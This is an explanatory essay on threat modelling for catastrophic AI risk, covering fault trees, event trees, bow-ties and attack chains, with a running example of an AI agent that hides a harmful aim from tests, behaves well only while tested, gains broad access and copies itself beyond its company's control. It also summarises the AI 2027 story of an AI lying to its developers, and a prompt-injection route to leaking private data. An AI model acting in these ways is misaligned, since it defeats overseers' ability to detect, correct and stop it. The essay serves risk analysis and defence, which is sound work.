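# Threat modelling for advanced AI: mapping the steps to catastrophe and choosing where to intervene

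## What a threat model is and where the method comes from

Threat modelling for advanced AI is a method of working out how AI systems could cause a catastrophe and what particular people could do to prevent it. An analyst takes an account of how things might go wrong, breaks it into steps, checks why each step should lead to the next, and looks for places where a developer, a government or somebody else could intervene. The method borrows from nuclear engineering and computer security, where analysts usually had an existing reactor or network to study. Advanced AI is harder to analyse, partly because some of the systems do not exist yet.

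### Basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In AI it is usually a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, or a tendency, such as misreporting whether a task is finished. A pathway is one sequence of steps from a hazard to a harm, which is the damage that occurs if every step happens. One hazard can start several pathways, and it may exist in a system for years without hurting anyone because some later step never happens.

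Writers commonly divide pathways by whether a person or the AI system itself causes the damage. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is most dangerous when it leads to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, drawing on research he did at OpenAI, proposes that the field drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His objection has merit for threat modelling, because a single pathway can contain both. For example, a thief might steal a system to misuse it and then find that it does not follow the thief's orders either.

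There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. Some authors count only existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Others grade the damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one scale with six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. An argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith includes both a level of damage and an existential outcome. As summarised in *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), AI systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and some of that power-seeking then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The wider meaning suits threat modelling better, because a trillion-dollar disaster is worth preventing in itself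 and may also lead to an existential one. In this wider sense, a catastrophe is mass death, economic damage on that scale or a lasting loss of control, with extinction as the most severe case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) has a similar scope. It covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control, but excludes job losses and biased algorithms.

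### The definition

A threat model is an account of how a particular risk could lead, step by step, to a particular harm. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much AI safety writing, defines it more briefly as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". A usable account differs from a loose one mostly in its completeness. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to contain the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (including what people do), the barriers that might stop the sequence, and the final harm.

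Rohin Shah did much to spread the term "threat model" in AI safety. He gave a talk on it in February 2021, shortly after joining DeepMind's safety team. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, find it very hard to decide what to work on. Shah's answer, given in the abstract in *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, is to start from a story that runs from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, then judge research by how much less likely it makes that story.

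In his slides for the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into two parts. The development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately defines loosely as a powerful AI system. The risk model explains how that system then leads to catastrophe. He shows why both parts matter by considering what happens when one is missing.

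A "utility maximiser" is a system that always picks the action that scores best on some fixed measure of value. The old worry about such a system includes a risk model, in which its plans lead it to seek power, resources and its own survival. Remedies follow fairly easily, such as building systems that maximise less hard or that learn the right measure from human behaviour. But the worry doesn't include an account of how anyone would come to build such a machine, so Shah's slide has only a shrug for how likely it is. Shah also finds it plausible that AGI could grow out of language models or deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by reward). Without a risk model for these routes, though, he has no idea what to fix, so here the slide has a shrug for solutions.

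Shah's own candidate has both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has a large effect on the world, but it no longer does what people want. Each part suggests work for researchers, who could search for situations in which the system generalises badly, inspect the network to see whether it learned the intended concept, or have the system fall back on a safe default when circumstances look unfamiliar. Shah also insists that both halves use the same notion of AGI, so that the kind of system developers are said to build is also the kind that causes the disaster. He thought at the time that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half.

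Some authors use the term more narrowly. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for pathways with an adversary who intends harm, and use "risk modelling" for the general activity, though they note that other sources include threats without an adversary. Meta's safety policy also uses the narrow sense, defining threat modelling as a structured way of identifying how "threat actors" could use its most advanced AI to produce catastrophic outcomes, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies. Work on misalignment needs the wide sense, because there may be no outside attacker.

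Writing a threat model does not commit anyone to thinking that the threat is large. In its research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Priorities Institute calls for threat modelling and equally welcomes careful arguments against a risk. An analyst who lays out a pathway and finds a step that nobody can make plausible has produced a useful result.

### Four things people confuse with it

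The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large catalogue of risks, and Jackson and colleagues point out that many of its entries overlap. Such a list helps an analyst notice hazards they would otherwise have missed, but it does not show how a hazard leads to harm or whether two entries are steps in the same pathway.

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, while a threat model describes how the event could come about. Either can be done without the other. Someone can put a one-in-ten chance on a disaster, for example, without any idea of the route to it. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an overview of ten ways to approach the subject, treats forecasting and threat modelling as separate activities. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, which weakens a forecast, but a threat model needs details because people act on them. Estimating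 how likely a pathway is involves both activities because, as Touzet and colleagues argue, the estimate needs a coherent account of how the harm would happen.

Capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, are easier to mistake for threat models because developers publish so many of them. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test is evidence about a hazard, but it doesn't show who would use the skill, against which target, or what defences they would meet. Meta's policy combines capability tests with threat modelling. The company describes scenarios that form an essential part of a longer pathway to catastrophe, then tests whether its model "uniquely enables" that part. A positive result would trigger further threat modelling to find out whether the catastrophe could happen or whether other barriers remain. The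 reviewers thought that Meta could identify the individual steps of each pathway more precisely.

The method most similar to threat modelling is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). People writing a safety case start from the claim that the system is safe and gather enough evidence to support it, while threat modellers start from a hazard or a harm and look for ways things can go wrong. Touzet and colleagues think that someone arguing for safety needs only enough evidence to make the argument credible, and so may never explore failures that the argument does not cover. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has warned that a persuasive case for safety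 can hide failure scenarios that nobody has examined.

That criticism is fairer to some safety cases than to others. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the British safety engineering tradition, say that a proper safety case rests on hazard identification and risk assessment throughout a system's life. They criticise recent work on AI for concentrating on arguments made after development, when a company is about to release a model. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made during design, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only a small part of the argument. On this view, a good safety case is built partly on a threat model. Touzet and colleagues accept that the results of risk modelling can serve as evidence in a safety case, so the disagreement is about how much of the mapping people actually do when they write safety cases.

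### Reactors, hackers and AI safety forums

The practice of breaking a catastrophe into smaller events owes much to nuclear power. Reactor safety in the early Cold War rested on a conservative, qualitative approach. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* traces a decades-long search for accident probabilities, which culminated in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two kinds of diagram that connect failures to their causes and consequences. The *Reactor Safety Study* divided a reactor accident into smaller, observable events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using the logic of the diagram.

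In September 1978, an outside review group praised the study's method but, according to the NRC's history of the episode, called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also objected to the executive summary, which was soothing in tone and ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, conceded that the peer review had been inadequate, and accepted the group's criticism of the study's absolute risk values. In 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It involved both a small loss of coolant and operator error, which the study had already identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

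One accident cannot show that a probability was right, but this one did show that mapping pathways could reveal the right weaknesses even while the probabilities were disputed. That is encouraging for AI, where reliable figures are scarce. However, Jackson and colleagues note that the nuclear method assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance, and that general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings fit this assumption poorly.

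The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where analysts assume an opponent who thinks. A security analyst lists what is worth protecting and then takes the attacker's point of view. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, with the ways of reaching it branching out below. An attack chain, or "kill chain", is the series of stages an attacker must complete, so a defender who blocks one stage can stop the attack, at least until the attacker finds a way round. Analysts also use checklists such as STRIDE, which has six categories of threat, including tampering and denial of service, that they apply to a diagram of how data moves through a system. Jackson and colleagues find these tools useful for breaking an attack into steps, but point out that they were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities and do not trace how a given AI capability makes a given attack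 possible.

AI safety writers came to threat modelling through stories. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" appeared on LessWrong in March 2019, and several posts in 2021 told, compared or surveyed scenarios of AI takeover. In November 2022, DeepMind's safety team tried to organise this literature. Kenton and colleagues reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of existing threat models. They liked Carlsmith's argument partly because he splits it into claims that must all be true, which helps people estimate probabilities and find exactly where they disagree. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), classifies threat models by the technical cause of the danger and by the path from that cause to existential catastrophe. It also includes a threat model that some members of the team could agree on. The team said it did this work to come up with better research projects and to choose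 between them.

### What the method is for

Stein-Perlman defines the goal of threat modelling more broadly than research, as "deeply understanding one or more risks for the purpose of informing interventions". A good causal model of a threat lets people identify points of intervention and work out what countering the threat would require. These benefits are separate, since a company might know it could intervene by restricting who can use a model without knowing how strict the restriction must be to make a difference. Stein-Perlman also expects strategists to use a simplified version of the technical story that keeps the conditions for averting the threat but leaves out the mechanisms behind them. He lists theories of victory, which begin from a future that goes well, as a separate approach that can draw on threat models.

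Many accounts of AI risk are too vague to be useful. The sentence "AI systems become more capable than people, turn out to have the wrong goals, and take over" might be true, but an engineer cannot tell from it which behaviour to test for, and a legislator cannot tell whether to regulate the training of AI systems, their release or the sale of computer chips. A sceptic cannot tell exactly what to dispute, because "take over" might mean any of a dozen separate events. Suppose we replace "take over" with the narrower claim that the system gains control of the computers it runs on and nobody at the company notices for a week. The security staff can then ask who is able to grant that control, which alarm should go off, and why it would stay silent for seven days.

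## Turning a story of catastrophe into steps and arrows

Many threat models begin as a remark. An engineer at an AI company might say, "One of our agents could turn out to have a harmful aim and get loose, or somebody could steal the model behind it, and then we'd never get it back." An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code, and the model is the trained network it runs on. The worry is reasonable, but nobody can act on it yet.

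To diagram a possible catastrophe, an analyst states the harm exactly, traces back from it and forward from the hazard, and writes each step as an event that people could observe. The analyst then names who acts at each step, asks what else must be true, and looks for other routes to the same step. AI researchers have drawn such diagrams for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses two kinds of diagram from risk analysis to show how combinations of events could lead to a catastrophe caused by an AI much more intelligent than people, and which interventions could prevent it.

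### From the harm back and from the hazard forward

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a manual on how complex systems fail, tells analysts to start by writing down criteria for whether the failure has occurred. For example, if a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, it fails when two of them don't run that long. NASA warns that a surprising number of analyses have gone wrong because the analyst never checked these criteria with the decision-maker.

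At the invented company, "we'd never get it back" might refer to lost profits or to a disaster. If the directors are worried about mass death, the harm could be defined as "the AI's actions have killed more than a million people". The threshold is arbitrary, but without one, two analysts could draw the same boxes and mean different events. A smaller harm might also need a different diagram, because fewer things would have to go wrong.

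NASA's advice for tracing backwards is to "think small". For each event, the analyst looks for the immediate events that are necessary and sufficient to produce it, because jumping to the original cause would miss everything in between. When no water comes out of a tap, the immediate explanation is that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The analyst checks the tap before moving to the pipe, then to the valve before it, and eventually to the water company.

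Similarly, the step just before a million deaths is the failure of every attempt to stop a harmful AI that is already at large, not a badly designed test at the company. Before that, the AI must have got outside anyone's control, and the engineer's remark contains two ways this could happen.

Tracing forwards means starting with a hazard and asking what could happen next. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that takes in outside documents as reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the document and forwards private data to the attacker. An analyst working backwards from "someone leaks private data" might never have thought of the document.

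Wisakanto et al. and NASA both recommend working in both directions. Tracing back from the harm keeps the analysis on the outcome that matters, while tracing forward from the hazard brings in possibilities that nobody had connected with that outcome. If the two traces don't meet, the analyst has either left out a step or has no good reason to think the hazard leads to the harm.

### Filling in the boxes

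NASA wants the text in each box to specify what goes wrong and when. One intermediate step that Wisakanto and colleagues list is "automated audit systems miss high-volume illicit financial transactions", which an investigator could confirm from bank records. "Oversight weakens" would be a poor substitute, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it had happened. A step can meet this standard even if nobody notices it at the time. For instance, an agent's harmful aim is invisible, but an investigator could later find that the agent had repeatedly worked towards a result its developer had forbidden.

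The box should also name whoever acts. NASA gives the example of a drawbridge that suddenly rises because the attendant gives the command at the wrong moment. The bridge works correctly, so a diagram of the machinery alone would show no fault. NASA therefore counts the attendant as part of the system. Similarly, a box that reads "the agent gets access" leaves out the manager who has to approve the access, who is the person to talk to.

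The analyst next adds the conditions that the story takes for granted. A pump needs electricity, for example, and NASA considers it good practice to show such outside supplies on the diagram, along with their assumed state. In the example of the escaped agent, one condition is that there are enough computers outside the company for it to run on. Another is that managers give broad access only to agents that have passed the tests, so the agent cannot get that access unless the tests fail to detect its aim.

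That assumption may be wrong, and an analyst would test it by looking for other routes. Managers might learn about the harmful aim and still grant access because a competitor is about to overtake them. A real company would have to rule this out or draw it as another route. The example omits it for simplicity, leaving theft as the only alternative to the agent's own escape.

The finished example has eight numbered steps.

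| Step | What an investigator would find | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer trains an agent with a harmful aim | The agent repeatedly works towards a result that the company has forbidden | Training team |
| 2. Tests miss the aim | The company approves a test report that does not mention it | Testing team |
| 3. The agent gets broad access inside the company | The agent has working accounts on the company's main systems | Managers who approve access |
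| 4. The agent comes to run outside the company's control | A copy runs on computers that the company cannot switch off | The agent, and security staff who fail to stop it |
| 5. A thief steals the model | An outsider holds a complete copy | The thief, and security staff who fail to stop the theft |
| 6. The thief loses control of the copy | The thief has set the copy a harmful task and can no longer stop it | The thief |
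| 7. Containment fails | Thirty days after the first alarm, copies still run that nobody can shut down | Computing companies and governments |
| 8. Irreversible harm follows | The AI's actions have killed more than a million people | The AI, and those who fail to protect the public |

Steps 1 to 4 make up route one, and steps 5 and 6 make up route two. They join before step 7:

```
1 → 2 → 3 → 4 ──┐
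                ├──→ harmful AI outside ──→ 7 ──→ 8
5 → 6 ──────────┘    anyone's control
```

The box in the middle has no number because it represents the situation after either step 4 or step 6 has happened, rather than a further event. Route two does not depend on step 1, since the thief supplies the harmful task. A well-behaved model can therefore still be used to cause this catastrophe.

### Four meanings of an arrow

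People who draw such diagrams usually describe the boxes more carefully than the arrows. In *Representing theories of change*, Davies (2018) examined the diagrams that aid organisations draw to explain how a programme will lead to results, and he thinks a widespread weakness is that they describe the connections between events poorly. An arrow can mean that one step precedes another, makes it possible, makes it more likely, or is sufficient for it, and the difference matters when someone proposes to "break" the arrow.

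Suppose the arrow from step 2 to step 3 means only that testing comes before access. The company could break that arrow by giving agents access first and testing them afterwards, which would make everyone less safe. An arrow that shows only the order of events can help people work out how much warning they would have, but it doesn't represent a causal link they could cut.

The arrow from step 3 to step 4 represents a stronger claim, that the agent needs broad access to get a copy of itself out of the company. If that is right, the company could prevent the escape by refusing the access, which prevents step 3. It could also grant the access but make sure that none of the agent's accounts can send the model's files to outside computers. The agent would then still reach step 3 but could not get from there to step 4. Either measure closes route one completely if it works, but neither stops the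 thief.

"Makes more likely" is a weaker link than "makes possible". If the stolen model already has a harmful aim of its own, the thief will probably find it harder to control, so a careful analyst might add a dashed arrow from step 1 to step 6. But thieves can also lose control of a well-behaved model through carelessness, so removing the harmful aim would make step 6 less likely, not impossible. Anyone who claims to have broken the dashed arrow should say how much less likely step 6 has become. If the directors misread the arrow as "makes possible", they might conclude that a well-behaved model is safe to lose and cut the budget for guarding it.

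Finally, the arrow from step 7 to step 8 might mean that failed containment is sufficient for mass death. This would be a very strong claim, because it implies that nothing anyone did after the thirtieth day could keep the death toll below a million. Breaking the arrow would mean making the claim false, perhaps by protecting hospitals and water supplies so well that a harmful AI at large could not kill that many people. The arrows into the middle box are also claims of sufficiency, but they are true by definition. Nobody can break them, so the only option is to prevent both step 4 and step 6, since either one is sufficient.

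Many steps are neither sufficient nor necessary for the catastrophe. Broad access does not cause an escape by itself, because the agent must also have a reason to leave, and the catastrophe can happen without broad access if someone steals the AI. But access is a necessary part of one combination of steps that would be enough to put a harmful AI at large. *Making causal claims*, a brief for people who evaluate programmes, calls such a factor a "contributory cause". An analyst can show this on a diagram by marking which arrows into a box work only in combination and which work alone.

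It also helps to label each arrow with its mechanism. Wisakanto and colleagues use labels such as "targeted misuse", "accumulation" and "compounding" for the ways a risk passes from one step to the next. These labels describe how one step leads to another but not whether the link is necessary, sufficient or merely likely, so an arrow needs a label for that too.

### A published scenario as a flowchart

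*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws simple pathways for six commonly discussed risks. Each pathway separates the hazard, the event (an occurrence or change in circumstances) and the resulting consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model good at attacking computers, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure.

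Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Because capabilities can help as well as harm, Chin generally treats them as hazards, but admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. The hazard on both routes of the running example would then be what the model can do, and the harmful aim in step 1 would be another source of risk. Someone who works on misalignment might prefer to call the aim the hazard. The choice matters little as long as the aim appears on the diagram.

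The three categories suit some risks better than others. Chin finds no single event in the pathway from power-hungry data centres to environmental damage, because the harm builds up continuously. For war resulting from international competition over AI, Chin's entry under "event" is that any event could trigger it. That may well be true, but it gives nobody a particular step to prevent. (Risks with feedback loops cause even more trouble for a chain of boxes.)

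Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control had a different problem, a shortage of material. According to Chin, people who argue for this risk typically claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligent AI, without spelling out the physical steps. Chin therefore took the steps from *AI 2027*, a work of fiction by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025).

In that story, the leading American AI company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's AI develops its own aims and begins to plot against its developers. Researchers then discover it has been lying to them about work that could have exposed it. The company and senior defence officials must decide whether to go back to a weaker model, with China only a few months behind. In one of the two endings, they keep using the stronger model. The government deploys the AI throughout the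 military, the AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots, and once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

Chin reduces this to a hazard (an AI with superintelligent capabilities), an event (the AI creates biological weapons and builds drones) and a consequence (human extinction). In Chin's flowchart, people develop and deploy the AI, which then acts in the physical world with catastrophic results. Chin places most of the countermeasures near the start, and would halt development when, for example, models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

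Converting the story into steps and arrows lets a reader compare it with five other risks in the same format, and ask of each one whether people should act before the hazard exists or afterwards. Removing the invented names and dates makes it easier to dispute the pathway without arguing about the plot. The conversion also makes Chin's choice of countermeasures easy to question. If almost all of them come before the AI exists, they offer very little to anyone who thinks companies will build it regardless.

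However, the short version leaves out the parts of the story in which people had a choice. The hazard, event and consequence don't include the theft, the moment when the researchers catch the AI lying, or the decision to carry on. The two endings split at that decision, and in the other one the company brings in outside researchers and catches misalignment as it emerges. A company director who reads the story can at least ask what the board would do with similar evidence, but "an AI with superintelligent capabilities" doesn't prompt that question. Chin also treats international competition as a separate risk, although in *AI 2027* the race with China is a large part of why OpenBrain doesn't stop. Chin does acknowledge that real risks interact, and presents each pathway as only one possible scenario.

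Chin describes the flowcharts as causal pathways, so their arrows must mean more than "precedes". That still leaves three possible meanings, and the choice between them matters for this story. If a superintelligent AI only makes extinction possible, good defences might prevent extinction even after the AI exists. But Chin is right to put almost all the effort into preventing the AI from existing if its existence is sufficient for extinction.

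### How fine the steps should be

A diagram has no correct number of boxes. NASA recommends breaking a failure down to the level with the best data on failure rates. Analysts should go further when somebody must decide something about a smaller part, or when they cannot show that two events are independent, for instance because both depend on the same power supply. The advice about data does not help much with AI, since nobody has data on how often thieves lose control of stolen models, but the other two reasons for adding detail apply equally well to AI.

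To run outside the company in step 4, the agent has to get a copy of the model, move it past the company's network defences and find other computers to run it on. One team guards the stored model, another watches the network, and the outside computers belong to someone else. Splitting the step into three would therefore give three groups something different to do.

Splitting step 2 into forty boxes, one for each test, would be less useful. If the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends, all forty tests might fail together, even though the diagram would make them look like separate safeguards. The analyst would do better to draw one box for the agent's ability to recognise a test, with arrows to the tests it could defeat.

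The right level of detail also depends on the kind of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues expect a direct technical harm to need fewer and more technical steps than one that spreads through society. Because time is limited, they would rather analysts cover many risks roughly than examine a few in depth, and they defend this as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is sensible for a first survey, but a company deciding which accounts to give its agent needs much more detail, though only about that part of the pathway.

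Analysts can also put detail in the wrong place because they know some parts of a pathway better than others. The running example has this fault, since six of its eight steps happen before the AI is at large, and step 7 alone covers everything the rest of the world does to contain it. That may suit the company that drew the diagram, but a government would probably want to start by splitting step 7.

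### The objection from concreteness

A story detailed enough to act on is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded the *AI 2027* scenario and started again many times, and they still warn that "much of this is guesswork". They wrote a concrete scenario because they found claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they accepted that it would show only one of many possible futures.

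Critics reasonably worry that an expert who spots one mistake may dismiss the whole story, including parts that don't depend on it. They also worry that people who believe the story may prepare too narrowly for its details. For example, a company that had read about Chinese spies stealing a model might watch closely for foreign hackers and forget about its own employees.

Still, a specific mistake is easier to correct than a vague one. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the part of the racing ending in which everyone dies. It argues that a biological catastrophe is "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes", and asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI instead of only the attacker. In terms of arrows, the objection is that a hostile superintelligence is not sufficient for extinction. It also suggests an intervention, which is trying to equip defenders with such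 AI in time. The objection does not affect earlier steps, such as a company carrying on after catching its AI in a lie, because those do not depend on which weapon the AI would eventually use.

This suggests a broader reply to the critics. A step can matter even if no story containing it comes true. Suppose there are twenty stories of catastrophe, each with a one in 200 chance of happening, and at most one can happen. Each story is unlikely, but the chance that one of them comes true is one in ten. If all twenty require a manager to give broad access to an agent with a harmful aim, reliably preventing that step removes the entire one in ten chance, provided no new route opens up. The two routes in the running example overlap in a similar way. Someone who is sure that the company's tests would catch a harmful aim can reject step 2 and still have reason to plan for containment, because the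 thief's route leads there too.

Analysts can look for shared steps by changing a story's assumptions and checking which steps remain. *AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, OpenBrain. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind it, a situation it presents as closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. It also reconsiders the ending in which OpenBrain discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. The question of what a developer does with evidence of misalignment therefore remains even when the number of companies changes. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, goes further by making its scenarios deliberately diverse, so that policymakers can test policies against a range of futures and keep the policies that hold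 up.

The reply has limits, because stories can agree for bad reasons. Twenty authors who have read *AI 2027* may repeat its steps without independent grounds for them. Stories also agree more easily when the wording is vague. "Humans lose control" fits almost every account of an AI takeover, mainly because it leaves out who loses control of what. A shared step is more useful if the analyst can write it as an observable event with an actor and still find it in most of the stories. "Managers give the agent accounts on the company's main systems" is specific enough that someone could count the stories that include it.

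## The main kinds of diagram and what each can show

The flowchart of the running example puts the steps in order, but its arrows don't show whether a box requires everything that leads into it or just one of those things. Route one, for instance, requires all of steps 1 to 4, while the box in the middle requires only one of the two routes. Risk analysts have several kinds of diagram that show this logic. Each is used to answer a different question, so the choice of diagram affects which dangers an analyst will notice.

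### Fault trees

A fault tree answers the question "What combinations of events could produce this harm?" The harm goes at the top, as the "top event", with its causes below. Gates join each event to the events below it. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. As a fault tree, the running example has three AND gates and one OR gate:

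```
            More than a million deaths
                        │
                       AND
         ┌──────────────┼──────────────┐
         │              │              │
 Harmful AI outside     7              8
  anyone's control
         │
         OR
    ┌────┴──────┐
   AND         AND
1, 2, 3, 4     5, 6
```

A box in this tree has to cover slightly less than the step with the same number. The deaths can't be one of their own causes, so box 8 covers only what the last step adds, which is that the AI attacks people on a huge scale and nobody protects them in time. If failed containment were enough to cause a million deaths, the tree wouldn't need box 8.

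Each of the eight events either happens or doesn't, which gives 256 combinations, and 19 of them lead to the harm. All but two of the 19 contain events that make no difference, such as a theft on top of a successful escape. Analysts strip these out by looking for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to produce the harm, so the rest of the set would not be enough if any one event were missing. Ordinary algebra will find the sets if we write AND as multiplication and OR as addition, with E1 for the event in box 1 and so on:

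```
harm = E7·E8·(E1·E2·E3·E4 + E5·E6)
     = E1·E2·E3·E4·E7·E8 + E5·E6·E7·E8
```

The two products in the last line are the minimal cut sets. Steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 together produce the harm, and so do steps 5, 6, 7 and 8. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which pathways to estimate and guard against first. But the length of a set is a poor guide to its importance, because four unlikely events can be less dangerous than six likely ones.

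Someone who wants to prevent the harm needs the opposite calculation. A minimal path set is a smallest set of events whose prevention rules the harm out, within the diagram. To find these sets, the analyst replaces each event with its prevention (P1 for preventing step 1, and so on) and swaps the two kinds of gate:

```
no harm = P7 + P8 + (P1 + P2 + P3 + P4)·(P5 + P6)
```

Multiplying this out gives ten minimal path sets. Preventing either step 7 or step 8 is enough by itself. The other eight sets each contain one step from each route, such as steps 3 and 5. A director who pays only for better tests has not completed a path set, because the tests do nothing to stop the thief. The tests may still be good value, since they make one of the two cut sets less likely.

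Basic fault trees don't show the order of events, because an AND gate gives the same result whatever order they happen in. The tree therefore doesn't show that the agent needs its access before it can escape. It also has no gate for "makes more likely", which is what the dashed arrow from step 1 to step 6 means.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe another problem, which is specific to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, then combine the failure rates of the parts. They can't divide a neural network this way, and an AI system may cause trouble in ways that nobody has included in the diagram. If the company refuses the agent access, the tree shows that route as blocked, but a real agent might look for another one.

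### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree starts from one event and shows the outcomes it could lead to. The analyst lists the safeguards in the order they would operate and splits the tree at each one into a branch for success and a branch for failure. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

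For route one of the running example, the tree starts with step 1 and has five safeguards. The sequence stops as soon as one of them works, so there are six endings:

| First safeguard that works | How things end |
|---|---|
| Testing | The company finds the harmful aim and can retrain the agent |
| Control of access | The agent stays in a restricted role, and nobody knows about its aim |
| Company security | The agent tries to escape and fails |
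| Containment | Copies run outside the company, but others shut them down within thirty days |
| Protection of the public | Copies are still running, but fewer than a million people die |
| None | More than a million people die |

The fault tree treats the first five endings alike because none of them is the top event, but in practice they are very different. After the second, the company still has an agent with a harmful aim and may give it access next month. The fifth counts as a success even if 900,000 people die, so the directors ought to reconsider how they defined the harm.

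An event tree can have only one starting event, so the theft needs its own tree. Event trees also treat each safeguard as either working or failing completely. If later safeguards still matter after an earlier one has worked, each safeguard doubles the number of endings, so ten safeguards produce 1,024.

Analysts often combine the two methods. Touzet and colleagues describe using an event tree to lay out the sequence of events and a fault tree to show how each safeguard in it could fail. A bow-tie diagram joins the two, with a critical event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The analyst then adds barriers on both sides. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system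 misbehave) and limits on computing power, and those on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown.

In the running example, the unnumbered box would be the knot of the bow-tie. The company and its security staff could work on the left side while governments and computing firms worked on the right. The diagram can make a system look safer than it is because it shows every barrier separately. If the same security team has to stop both the escape and the theft, poor work by that team weakens both barriers. Gradual harm, such as the environmental damage in Chin's pathways, has no critical event to put in the middle.

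### Attack chains

An attack chain is the natural way to expand step 5, the theft, into the stages the thief must complete. Security analysts can take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods by purpose, with phishing, for example, under "Initial Access". Jackson and colleagues describe a set of models that use the catalogue to divide AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. The modellers then ask whether AI would increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step or the damage.

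According to Jackson and colleagues, no comparable catalogue exists for loss of control, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company can therefore base its account of the thief on a record of real break-ins, but would have to work out the agent's escape largely from first principles. Most such models also treat the defenders' behaviour as fixed, although in a real attack, which may last for weeks, both sides keep changing what they do. An attack chain also cannot show harm that has no attacker, such as an accident during testing.

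### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

In a Bayesian network, each box represents something uncertain, and the arrows show which uncertainties depend on which. Each box has a table giving its probability for every combination of values in the boxes that point to it. An analyst can use the network to work out how learning one thing should change their other estimates. The network can represent the dashed arrow from step 1 to step 6 because the table for step 6 can give a higher probability when the stolen model has a harmful aim than when it doesn't.

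An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions, whose values somebody chooses. The company might add a decision about how many security staff to hire, with arrows to both step 4 and step 5. The diagram would then show the shared weakness that the bow-tie hides.

This flexibility is expensive. A box that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight rows in its table, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Somebody has to supply the probabilities, often without much data. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. If attackers adapt to a defence and the defenders respond, the network needs extra machinery, such as a separate copy of each box for each month. (Systems-theoretic hazard analysis starts from such loops of control and feedback.)

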